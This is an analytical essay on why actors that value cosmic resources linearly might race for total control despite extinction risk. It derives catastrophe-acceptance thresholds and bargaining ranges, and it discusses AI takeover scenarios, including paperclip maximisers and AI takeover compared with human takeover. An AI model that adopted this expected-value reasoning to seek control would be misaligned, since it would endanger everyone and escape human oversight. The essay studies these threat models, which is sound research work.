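# Why Actors with Linear Returns to Cosmic Resources May Risk Catastrophe for Total Control

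## What is a linear-value actor, and what choice does it face?

A linear-value actor is a person, group, state or AI that values each further unit of resources as much as the last. Ten galaxies are worth ten times as much to it as one. Few people value money or land this way, since a second house usually matters less than the first. Whoever first builds a powerful enough AI system might end up deciding the future of everything that a civilisation from Earth can reach. A linear-value actor has an unusually strong reason to try for that position, even if the attempt could kill everyone.

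Suppose a linear-value actor can either sign an agreement that guarantees it 10% of all reachable resources, or refuse and race for total control, meaning that it alone would decide what to do with all of them. If it loses the race, it gets nothing. The race may also end in a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Say the actor puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and its chance of winning at 50% if there is no catastrophe. It then has a 40% chance of getting everything, so racing gives it 40% of the resources on average, compared with 10% from the agreement. A linear-value actor that sees no worth in a rival's victory will therefore race, despite the 20% chance of extinction. The highest risk of catastrophe it would accept, its acceptance threshold, depends on the size of the guaranteed share and on its odds of winning.

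### What the race is for

Cosmic resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The expansion of space puts about 95% of the galaxies now visible permanently beyond our influence. About 20 billion galaxies remain, with at least 10²¹ stars, or 100 billion for each of ten billion people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these resources the cosmic endowment in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, puts the endowment at no less than 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives as emulations (minds simulated on computers).

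The safe tenth in the example is therefore about two billion galaxies, far more than anyone has ever owned. An actor that turns it down must have a purpose that more resources would always advance.

Total control is related to two of Bostrom's terms, but it also includes control of the galaxies. Katja Grace defines both terms in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets big enough for "complete world domination". A singleton is a single decision-making body for the whole world, strong enough to settle its major coordination problems.

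It is debatable whether any race offers this prize. In a guest section of the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or in wartime at least through a whole country or alliance, and big groups then overtake the small group that started ahead. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. If he is right, winning the race probably wouldn't deliver everything, so the expected payoff to a linear-value actor is lower and the example is less applicable.

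### Two curves

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, gives the standard account of such choices. The actor assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each option, it multiplies every outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. Then it picks the option with the highest total. Its choice therefore depends on how fast utility rises with resources, which is where a linear-value actor differs from a satiable actor, one that gets nearly everything it wants from a small share.

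| Share of cosmic resources | Utility to a linear-value actor | Utility to a satiable actor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One hundredth | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| One tenth | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| One half | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

The linear column plots as a straight line. The satiable column rises steeply and then flattens, following the formula 1 − e^(−50x), where x is the share and the 50 is purely illustrative. In the race from the example, a 40% chance of everything has a utility of 0.4 for both actors. The linear-value actor races because the safe tenth offered by the agreement has a utility of only 0.10. The satiable actor signs the agreement because it gets a utility of 0.993 from that tenth, and winning everything would add less than 0.01. It would need a better than 99% chance of winning to race.

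The same curve describes smaller bets. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A linear agent would gamble, since the bet is worth $50 on average. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the bet is worth about $38 to an agent whose utility follows this curve, with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar where the table has 50. That $38 is the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. The same agent still takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. An agent with diminishing returns will therefore gamble, but it needs better terms than a linear agent does.

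### Risk-neutral is not reckless

A linear-value actor is risk-neutral, so it never accepts a gamble that lowers the share of cosmic resources it expects to receive. It would be indifferent between a sure tenth of those resources and a one-in-ten chance of all of them with no danger of catastrophe. If the chance were one in eleven, it would take the sure tenth. A risk-seeking actor might accept worse odds. If its utility were the square of its share, for example, a sure tenth would have a utility of 0.01 and a one-in-twenty chance of everything would have an expected utility of 0.05, so it would choose the gamble even though doing so halves its expected share.

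A linear-value actor also has good reason to care about safety. In the original example, cutting the catastrophe risk from 20% to 10% raises its expected share from 0.40 to 0.45. The actor values that improvement as much as a certain gain of a billion galaxies, and would give up as much to get it.

A linear-value actor has no special dread of extinction. In the simple version of the choice, it ends up with nothing whether it loses the race or dies in it, so a catastrophe counts against racing only because it removes a chance to win. Nearly the same is true even of a more humane actor, such as a total utilitarian, who holds that the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. A total utilitarian minds every one of the ten billion deaths, but if the future could hold 10⁵⁸ lives, the direct harm of those deaths barely changes the sum.

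A linear-value actor meets two conditions. It values each unit of resources equally, and it judges a gamble only by its average result, not by how widely the results spread. These conditions are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) gives the example of a subject who takes a small sure sum over a slim chance of a fortune. She may dislike risk, or she may have no use for a fortune. Bostrom thinks that most people, offered 2,000 extra years of life for certain or a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, would take the 2,000, even if every year were equally good. The gamble is worth 3,000 years on average, so someone who makes that choice may value years linearly but does not meet the second condition.

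### Who might have such values

Total utilitarians are the clearest human case. A billion galaxies could support a billion times as many happy lives as one galaxy, as Bostrom notes, and are therefore worth a billion times as much to a utilitarian. (That settles the value of the resources. A utilitarian could still doubt the odds, or accept a moral rule against gambling with other people's lives.)

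Ordinary self-interest is usually not linear in resources. Bostrom guesses that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. People who care about rank are an exception, because they want more than their neighbour has, however much that is. Future technology might also let people buy things that no money can buy today. A billionaire now lives about as long as a millionaire, but if their minds ran on computers, the billionaire could buy a thousand times the computing power and perhaps a thousand times the lifespan. Physics would still limit these gains, because a single life has to run in sequence, and adding matter cannot speed up or lengthen a sequence without limit.

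In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom contrasts people with AIs while asking whether a project that could take over the world would do it. People do not usually stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states do not usually risk all their territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Both bets are fair, meaning that the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so a linear-value actor would be indifferent to them and would accept if the odds improved slightly. People and states mostly would still refuse, and Bostrom's explanation is that they get diminishing returns from most resources. "The same need not hold for AIs," he writes, so an AI might be more willing to take a risky path to control of the world.

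Larks, a commenter on Grace's guide, applied the point to the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Larks thought the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI without risk aversion or moral prohibitions might have found it worthwhile.

Larks was right to mention the prohibitions, because diminishing returns are only one of the reasons for restraint that Bostrom lists. Human organisations also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, or they stop looking once they find an outcome that is good enough. Their leaders are often unsure what a bid for power would bring. Conspirators have to worry that their colleagues will push them out afterwards, a problem a single unified AI would not have. So a human group with perfectly linear values might still hold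 back. The inference from linear values to racing is strongest for an agent that only maximises.

Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If each unit of resources makes the same number of paperclips, the AI is also risk-neutral in resources, and with an even chance of taking over the universe it would refuse any offer of less than half. Nobody has found such a goal in a real system, and the existing measurements of AI risk attitudes come from small hypothetical bets. In a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson and colleagues asked language models to choose between various sure amounts and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Because the sure amounts varied in whole tokens, a perfectly risk-neutral model would value the gamble at about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at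 9.49. The researchers think newer models have moved towards neutrality because they increasingly just calculate the expected value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception among the leading models, as it is more cautious and more sensitive to context.

When Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles in dollars and raised the average value from $10 to $10 million, all four frontier models they tested became more cautious. GPT-5.6 went from neutral to accepting a sure sum about 8% below the average, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10% below to 24% below. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a linear-value actor, which is reassuring. But $10 million is tiny compared with the value of a galaxy, and the researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. The results show that current models can readily make risk-neutral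 calculations but leave open whether any model has a goal that it would pursue linearly at cosmic scale.

### Why linear values may spread

The choice in the example matters more if linear values spread beyond some utilitarians and some hypothetical AIs. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this could happen. They write that linear values are very unusual today and that the people who hold them tend to be altruists, but they expect many more sorts of people to have such values in a technologically advanced society.

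One reason is that superintelligent AI could help people reflect, which might make them much more likely to adopt views that are linear in resources and that give the distant future as much weight as the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer this as plausible but do not develop it much, and other parts of their essay give reasons to doubt it. They suspect that most people would reject the idea of open-ended moral reflection, or would find their idealised, fully reflective selves alien and unappealing. Such people may be unwilling to take the AI's advice, in which case it would not change their behaviour.

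Their other reason is wealth. People with many wants spend first on whatever they value most per unit of resources. Their wants for food, comfort and security are soon satisfied, and further resources go to the wants whose value diminishes most slowly. For someone rich enough, that may be a want for which each extra unit is worth as much as the last. It need not be a noble one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or ever more shrines to their own image. MacAskill's summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the example of people collecting galaxies like stamps.

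Evidence from the very rich somewhat supports the suspicion that such wants would be selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return, to philanthropy. Great wealth has evidently not made most of its owners altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that, in the future, altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, 99% of linear-value actors would still want something else.

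An actor can be rich enough to value the next galaxy linearly and still be unwilling to gamble everything for it. Suppose nine tenths of what matters to a person follows the satiable column in the table, and one tenth follows the linear column. With a safe tenth of cosmic resources, this person values each additional galaxy almost exactly as much as the last. But the safe tenth already scores about 0.90, while a 40% chance of everything scores only 0.40, because losing the race would wipe out the person's comfortable life as well as their galaxies, so the person signs. Becoming rich would lead this person to race only if their satiable wants were secure whatever happened, or counted for very little.

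Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly consider how people would bargain after advanced AI has made them enormously rich. A race to build that AI comes before the wealth and before most of the reflection. The spread of linear values could make it much harder to agree later on how to divide the cosmos, but it matters less for the first race. In that race, the actors most likely to reason as in the example are those whose values are linear from the first unit of resources onwards.

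## When does a linear actor prefer racing to a guaranteed share?

In the example, a 40% chance of everything was worth far more to the actor than a guaranteed tenth. Racing becomes less attractive as the risk of catastrophe rises, and simple algebra gives the actor's acceptance threshold, c*, the risk above which it prefers the guaranteed share.

### The acceptance threshold

Write s for the guaranteed share, p for the actor's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens, and c for the probability of catastrophe. Assume for now that losing the race is worth nothing to the actor, just like extinction. The race avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − c, and the actor then wins with probability p. It therefore gets everything with probability (1 − c)p. Since everything counts as 1, this is also the expected value of racing. Signing is worth s, so the actor races when

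(1 − c)p > s.

Dividing both sides by p and rearranging gives c < 1 − s/p. The threshold is therefore

c* = 1 − s/p.

An actor with an even chance of winning that could have 10% of the resources for certain will race at any risk of catastrophe below 80%. An offer of 40% lowers that threshold to 20%, and an offer of 50% lowers it to zero, because half of everything for certain is as good to the actor as an even chance of all of it.

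A linear-value actor has a reason to race when its guaranteed share is smaller than its chance of winning, whatever the size of the share. An actor with a 90% chance of winning would turn down half of everything if the risk of catastrophe from racing were below 44%. If its chance were only 10%, it would accept a tenth however safe the race was, since racing could never give it more than a tenth on average.

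*Parity Promotes Peace* (2013) reaches a similar result for two rivals who can either fight over an indivisible prize or let a fair coin decide who gets it. A risk-neutral rival values the coin flip as much as a guaranteed half. Rivals of similar strength choose the coin flip to avoid the losses from fighting, but a much stronger rival prefers to fight. Catastrophe risk has the same effect as those losses on an actor deciding whether to race. An actor with a 55% chance of winning would refuse a guaranteed half only if the risk were below 9%.

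The same arithmetic applies to people who don't want to rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers whether to form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Forethought judges the government to be the worse option. An altruist who agrees is choosing a 99% chance of a full-value future over a guaranteed future worth 95% as much, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 5% to avoid the loss. The linear-value actor in the example accepts far more risk only because the safe option would leave it a tenth of the future.

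The rule also assumes that the guaranteed share is safe, and racing becomes more attractive if it isn't. If there is a 25% chance that the world is destroyed in some other way after the deal, a 40% share is worth only 0.30, and the threshold for an actor with even odds doubles from 20% to 40%.

### The same offer to other actors

For an actor with a different utility curve, the threshold becomes 1 − u(s)/p, where u(s) is the utility of the share on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The table gives this threshold for four actors, each with an even chance of winning and a guaranteed tenth on offer. The last column gives the smallest guaranteed share that would stop each actor from racing at a catastrophe risk of 20%.

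| Utility of a share x | Utility of a tenth | Acceptance threshold | Share needed at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.01 | 98% | 63% |
| x (linear) | 0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| √x (diminishing returns) | 0.32 | 37% | 16% |
| 1 − e^(−50x) (satiable) | 0.99 | never races | 1% |

Diminishing returns rule out racing only when they set in early enough. As before, the satiable actor signs, and would even if the race were perfectly safe. The square-root actor also has diminishing returns, since a tenth gives it almost a third of the value of everything, yet it would run a 37% risk of extinction rather than accept that tenth.

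An actor whose returns to resources diminish steeply enough can be satisfied with very little. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Thornley and MacAskill of Forethought, describes an AI that would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to an even chance of controlling the universe.

In the other direction, Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would build a brain only a quarter as valuable as the largest possible one, so this agent prefers an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. By the rule above, it would still prefer the gamble at any catastrophe risk below 50%. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a more extreme agent, whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. It already owns nearly everything, but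 stakes all of it on a one-in-eighty-billion chance of seizing the last human's house. A commenter on the post points out that such an agent would keep gambling until it had nothing left, so it is unlikely to become powerful.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, derive thresholds of the same form for the simpler choice of whether to build very powerful AI at all. Neither model includes a rival, so p is 1 and the threshold is one minus the ratio of the value of the safe outcome to the value of success. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. Launching it then raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%.

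That figure assumes that every year of life is equally valuable. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, so he also uses a curve from health economics in which each added year is worth slightly less than the one before. Under the simple rule, this curve would lower the 97% only to about 93%, because the prize is so much larger than what people already have.

Jones, an economist, uses utility curves that bend more sharply. He considers an AI that raises annual economic growth from 2% to 10% but might kill everyone when people first switch it on. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how sharply utility bends. A straight line has a γ of 0, and logarithmic utility has a γ of 1.

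| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of utility. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. A linear-value actor has a γ of 0, well inside the range that leads to this conclusion. It rejects some risks only because cosmic resources are finite and a guaranteed share is a non-negligible fraction of them.

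Jones also finds that satiable actors may accept large risks for longer lives. If the AI halves the death rate too, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose their value to people the way extra consumption soon does. A satiable actor could therefore race if the safe option left out something vital. The actor in the example would not, because two billion galaxies should be enough to support a long life.

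All these thresholds assume that an actor should maximise expected value. Some ethical theories reject the linear result by capping the total value of the future or by giving bad outcomes extra weight, as Pettigrew (2022) proposes in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

### If the rival wins

So far, we have assumed that losing is as bad as extinction. That is true for a paperclip maximiser whose rival has no interest in paperclips, but few human losers would see it that way, because they might survive, the winner might leave them something, and the winner might want some of the same things they do. The value of a rival's victory, v, includes all these possibilities. It is 1 if the actor likes the rival's future as much as its own total control, and 0 if the actor likes that future no better than extinction.

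A rival's values affect both options. Under the deal, the actor uses its share s, and the rival uses the remaining 1 − s, which is worth (1 − s)v to the actor. In a race without a catastrophe, the actor wins with probability p and otherwise gets v, for an average of p + (1 − p)v. Setting the two options equal gives

c* = 1 − [s + (1 − s)v] / [p + (1 − p)v].

For a guaranteed tenth and even odds of winning, the thresholds are as follows.

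| Value of the rival's victory | Value of the deal | Value of a race without catastrophe | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.25 | any risk |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4% |

An actor that thinks its rival would do half as well with the cosmos accepts a third of the risk it would accept if the rival's future were worthless. It still races if the risk is low enough, because its guaranteed share is smaller than its chance of winning. (The formula rearranges to (p − s)(1 − v) / [p + (1 − p)v], which is positive whenever p is larger than s and v is between 0 and 1.) But a small amount of common ground greatly reduces the risk the actor will accept, and finding it may be easier than offering a bigger share.

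Hostility has the opposite effect, even when it is mild. Once v falls below −1/9, the actor considers the deal worse than extinction, because the harm from the rival's nine tenths outweighs the good from the actor's one tenth. The actor would then race at any risk, since even certain catastrophe would be better than signing.

Pettigrew describes a future that would qualify, in which humanity survives for a billion years but most people live in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. He counts this future as exactly as bad as a long happy one is good, which makes v equal to −1. An actor who expected a rival to create this future could regard a race that would probably kill everyone as the humane choice. Rivals tend to judge each other harshly, so an actor may reach this view too easily.

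The terms of the deal could make signing more attractive. If v is −0.5 but the deal reliably prevents the rival from doing anything worse than leaving its nine tenths empty, signing is worth 0.10 instead of −0.35, so the actor no longer prefers extinction to signing. Without those terms it would race at any risk of extinction, and with them it would still race at risks of up to 60%.

### If the catastrophe leaves something behind

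A catastrophe may not leave the universe empty either. If the race ends with an AI that nobody can control, the AI might kill everyone and then use the galaxies for its own purposes. Someone who cares about happiness wherever it occurs might see some value in that future if the AIs were conscious and their lives went well. Call its value w. With v at 0 again, racing is now worth (1 − c)p + cw, and the threshold becomes

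c* = (p − s) / (p − w).

Suppose an actor can either race with an even chance of winning or take a guaranteed 40% share. If catastrophe is worth nothing to the actor (w = 0), it accepts a catastrophe risk of up to 20%. If w is 0.2, it accepts up to 33%, because catastrophe is less bad. If w is −0.2, perhaps because the AI would fill the galaxies with suffering, it accepts only up to 14%.

The effect is much stronger when the offer is small. If w is at least as large as s, even a certain AI takeover is no worse for the actor than the deal, so the actor would accept any risk short of certainty. An actor offered only a tenth meets this condition if it thinks a runaway AI's future would be at least a tenth as good as its own. Even slight optimism about AI values could therefore make a race more dangerous.

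An actor might even prefer the AI to its human rival. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AIs may well meet human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. It notes that current models are nicer and more honest than most people, that developers choose an AI's training data, and that people often profit from behaving badly.

But the comparison has to be with an AI that has actually seized control. *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* acknowledges that a takeover would suggest the training had failed, and that such an AI is more likely than a human to have alien values and create nothing worthwhile. The essay also describes a person who takes over as much worse than people in general. One reader of the essay concluded that a human takeover would still be better on average, though with significant uncertainty. An actor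 that seriously doubts which is worse should use similar numbers for v and w, and should not set one of them to zero out of habit, because the threshold is so sensitive to both.

### Can control be total and lasting?

In the calculations so far, the winner gets everything and keeps it permanently. Christiano doubts whether one team could outcompete the world, and so whether the winner would get everything. But even a complete victory might not last for billions of years, and most of the resources are available only to someone who can wait that long.

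Let k be the expected fraction of total control that a winner would hold, given that its power might be incomplete or fade. The threshold becomes 1 − s/(pk). With a guaranteed tenth and even odds, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 80% to 60%, so the actor is still very willing to race. With 40% guaranteed and the same odds, the actor stops racing once k falls to 0.8. Doubts about control therefore deter an actor with a good offer much more than one with a bad offer.

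*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to think that control could last. Forethought explains that digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload earlier versions to check that their goals have not changed. A ruler could have such agents enforce a constitution indefinitely. Tomasik is more doubtful because he thinks it would be very hard to preserve the goals of agents that keep learning and changing for billions of years. He also expects agents in galaxies that are out of contact to develop different goals and perhaps fight.

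Backups protect well against copying errors, but less well against Tomasik's worry. An agent that learns something important will have reason to act differently from its backup, and restoring the backup erases what it learned. A ruler with very simple goals could tolerate that loss more easily than one with complicated goals.

Value drift would also affect a guaranteed share. If galaxies held under a share would drift from the actor's values as fast as galaxies held under total control, drift reduces the value of both options by the same proportion and the threshold doesn't change. The objection only works if total control would lose value faster than a share would.

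Forethought considers it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are huge, targets are hard to hit and the defender can threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, a share would be secure once its owner had settled it. But a winner of the race would have to stop its own distant colonies from breaking away, and each would have the same defensive advantages. The winner's best chance of lasting control would be to fix its colonists' goals before they left.

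### Can the actor trust its estimates?

Nobody has good figures for p or c. Jones shows how much this can matter with a model in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility and a risk of 1% a year, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, but the chance of extinction over those years would be one in three. At 2% a year, society should never switch it on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and he says our uncertainty surely includes both.

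Testing might not settle such a question. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that an AI fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four tests in five on average. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

An actor offered a guaranteed 40% share, with even odds of winning a race, prefers racing only if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%, so it may need exactly the distinction that the tests cannot make. At the same odds, an actor offered 10% needs to be confident only that the risk is below 80%. Its estimate could be wrong by a factor of three and still lead to the choice its values favour. Unreliable risk estimates are therefore a weak objection to racing when the guaranteed share is small.

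Uncertainty about the risk does not by itself deter a linear-value actor, because it acts on the average. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 40%, it acts as if the risk were 20%. But it may gain by learning more before it chooses. Suppose it is offered a 40% share, has even odds of winning a race, and thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 60%. The average risk of 30% is above its threshold of 20%, so it signs and gets 0.40. If a perfect test could first reveal the risk, it would race at zero risk for an expected 0.50 and sign at 60% for 0.40, an average of 0.45. The test would therefore gain it an expected billion galaxies, provided the offer was still open afterwards.

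Biased estimates are more worrying than vague ones. Tomasik suggests that rival sides may each overrate their chances, or at least pretend to. An actor that believes it has a 70% chance of winning would refuse a guaranteed 40% share at any risk of catastrophe up to about 43%. If its true chance were 50%, it should refuse only at risks up to 20%. If its true chance were 35%, it should accept the share even if the race were perfectly safe. An actor that knows about this bias could correct for it by lowering its estimate of p, but the actors that most need to do this are probably the least likely to.

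### Should an actor that doubts its own values want everything?

Doubt about its own values does not by itself give an actor a reason to prefer a guaranteed share, even though total control would let it make a cosmic mistake if those values are wrong. If there is only a 60% chance that the actor's values are right, and a future run on wrong values is worth nothing, total control is worth 0.6 instead of 1, and a guaranteed tenth is worth 0.06 instead of 0.10. The doubt reduces both options by the same proportion, so if the rival's future is worth nothing, the threshold is still 80%.

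Doubt about its values makes an actor less willing to race only if the actor becomes more confident in its rival's values relative to its own. If the actor gives its own values a 60% chance of being right and its rival's a 30% chance, the rival's victory is worth half as much as its own, so v is 0.5 and the threshold is 27%. If it thinks both are equally likely to be right, v is 1 and it has no reason to race, because winning would gain it nothing and the race might kill everyone.

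This is harder if value is fragile, meaning that powerful optimisation for slightly wrong values would produce a future with almost nothing good in it. Most rivals would then produce nearly worthless futures, and an actor sure of its own values would have strong reason to seize control. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith discusses the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI risk want too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith rejects parts of the complaint but thinks it points to a real discomfort, which the fragility of value should deepen. But fragility should also make the actor doubt its own values, so it favours racing only if the actor exempts itself from that doubt. For example, if the actor's chance of being right falls from 60% to 6%, and its rival's falls from 30% to 3%, v is still 0.5 and the threshold has not moved.

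Planning to work out the right values after winning gives an actor little reason to race, since it could reflect just as long with a guaranteed tenth of the cosmos. Forethought also doubts that a ruler would follow through on this plan. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep its current preferences.

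## If a race destroys value, why would two linear actors not agree on a split?

The actor in the first example turned down a tenth of the cosmos because racing would give it 40% on average. It would have accepted 45%. If its rival also has linear values and an even chance of winning, the rival expects 40% too. Together they expect 80%, and the other 20% is the average loss from the risk of catastrophe. Each would do better with a guaranteed half, so something besides linear values has to explain why they would race.

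### The bargaining range

Suppose A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p if no catastrophe happens. They agree on p and on the catastrophe risk c, and neither sees any worth in the other's victory. A will accept no less than it expects from racing, which is (1 − c)p. B will accept no less than (1 − c)(1 − p). Together they demand

(1 − c)p + (1 − c)(1 − p) = 1 − c,

which leaves c to share out. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both prefer to racing, therefore has a width of c. With even odds and a 20% risk, A's share could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If A had an 80% chance of winning, its share could be anywhere between 64% and 84%. Unequal odds move the range but do not narrow it. The much stronger rival in *Parity Promotes Peace* chose to fight because the only alternative was a fair coin, and a coin weighted to match the odds would have satisfied it.

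The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his illustration, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In an AI race, the risk of catastrophe takes the place of the $20. It lowers A's expected payoff by cp and B's by c(1 − p), and these losses again add up to c.

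Fearon argued that an explanation of war must show why the two sides did not find a deal that avoided the losses of fighting. It is not enough, as was commonly thought, to show that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses. Likewise, the acceptance threshold determines when an actor will refuse a given offer, but it does not explain why nobody made a better one.

He needed three assumptions. Both sides know there is one true probability of winning, even if they estimate it differently. They can divide the prize as finely as they like. Both are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so neither prefers an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half.

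Linear actors only just meet the last condition. Two risk-averse states would gain from a deal even if war destroyed nothing, because it would spare them the gamble, but linear actors don't mind the gamble. Tomasik gives the example of a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. If fighting destroys nothing, both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a fight with those odds. Such actors therefore have a reason to agree only because the race is dangerous, and they gain less from a deal as the race becomes safer. At a risk of 1%, the range of splits that both prefer to racing is still worth 200 million galaxies, but a small error in either side's estimates would keep them from seeing it.

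Risk-seeking actors do not meet the condition. If both have the squared utility from the earlier table, each needs 63% of the resources, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and thinks few such leaders have existed, though Hitler may have been one. Two such actors could still do better than racing by tossing a fair coin for everything, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the race.

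The range also depends on how much each side values the other's victory. If both give it the same value v, the range's width becomes c(1 + v)/(1 − v). At a 20% risk, the range grows to 60% of the cosmos when v is 0.5 and shrinks to under 7% when v is −0.5. It vanishes when v is −1, because each side's gain is then exactly the other's loss. A catastrophe would not lower their combined payoff, so no deal to avoid one could make both better off.

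A split is easier to agree on if the two actors want different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, a faction that makes paperclips needs planets rich in iron and carbon, while a faction that runs happy simulations needs stars for energy. Suppose stars provide 80% of what the simulators want, and planets provide 80% of what the paperclip makers want. If each side takes what it needs most, both get 0.8, twice what they would expect from the race. Two linear actors that both want energy can't make this kind of trade, unless they find an outcome that serves both sets of values at once.

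### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, each demands 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so no split can satisfy both. If they agree on the risk, c, a split becomes possible once 1.4(1 − c) is no more than 1, which means c must be at least about 29%. If A still believes the risk is 20%, B has to believe it is about 37%. A split would also be possible at a 20% risk if each lowered its estimated chance of winning from 70% to 62.5%.

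An actor can also be too optimistic about safety. An article in TIME compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person sprints, betting that he can do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd. Such optimism reduces the range of splits both sides would accept, but cannot eliminate it alone. If two linear actors agree on the odds of winning and think the race is perfectly safe, their minimum demands still add up to only 100%. No split is acceptable to both only if their estimated chances of winning safely add up to more than 100%, which means at least one of them must be overrating its chance of victory.

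Fearon cites an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two rational agents with the same information about an event should assign it the same probability. If two rivals each think they have a 70% chance of winning, they must therefore have different information, or at least one of them must be reasoning badly. Bad reasoning need not be stupid, since analysts can honestly reach different conclusions from the same evidence about a complicated contest.

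In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that nobody can justifiably be confident of winning, because experts disagree even about what current systems can do, some research is secret, and states do not know what their rivals have stolen. For linear actors, this uncertainty matters only if it changes their estimates of their own chances. Two actors who have no idea who will win should each put their chance near one half, and then there is again a range of splits that both prefer to racing. But an actor that still puts its own chance at 70% will demand just as much as before, however uncertain it feels.

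A rational optimist should also learn from its rival's behaviour. If B turns down a generous offer, A has some evidence that B is stronger than A thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way about their chances of winning a war, though they often revised their views of how willing the other side was to fight.

Optimism can waste resources even without violence. Tomasik recalls a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates should cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. He had not heard of any organisation doing this, and offers overconfidence as one explanation.

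### What each side hides

Two rational actors may still fail to reach a deal if one has private information. Suppose B may have made a breakthrough that A cannot observe. A thinks B's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe is equally likely to be 30% or 60%. The risk of catastrophe is 20%, and A can make one final offer. B would accept 24% of the resources if its chance of winning is 30%, but would hold out for 48% if its chance is 60%.

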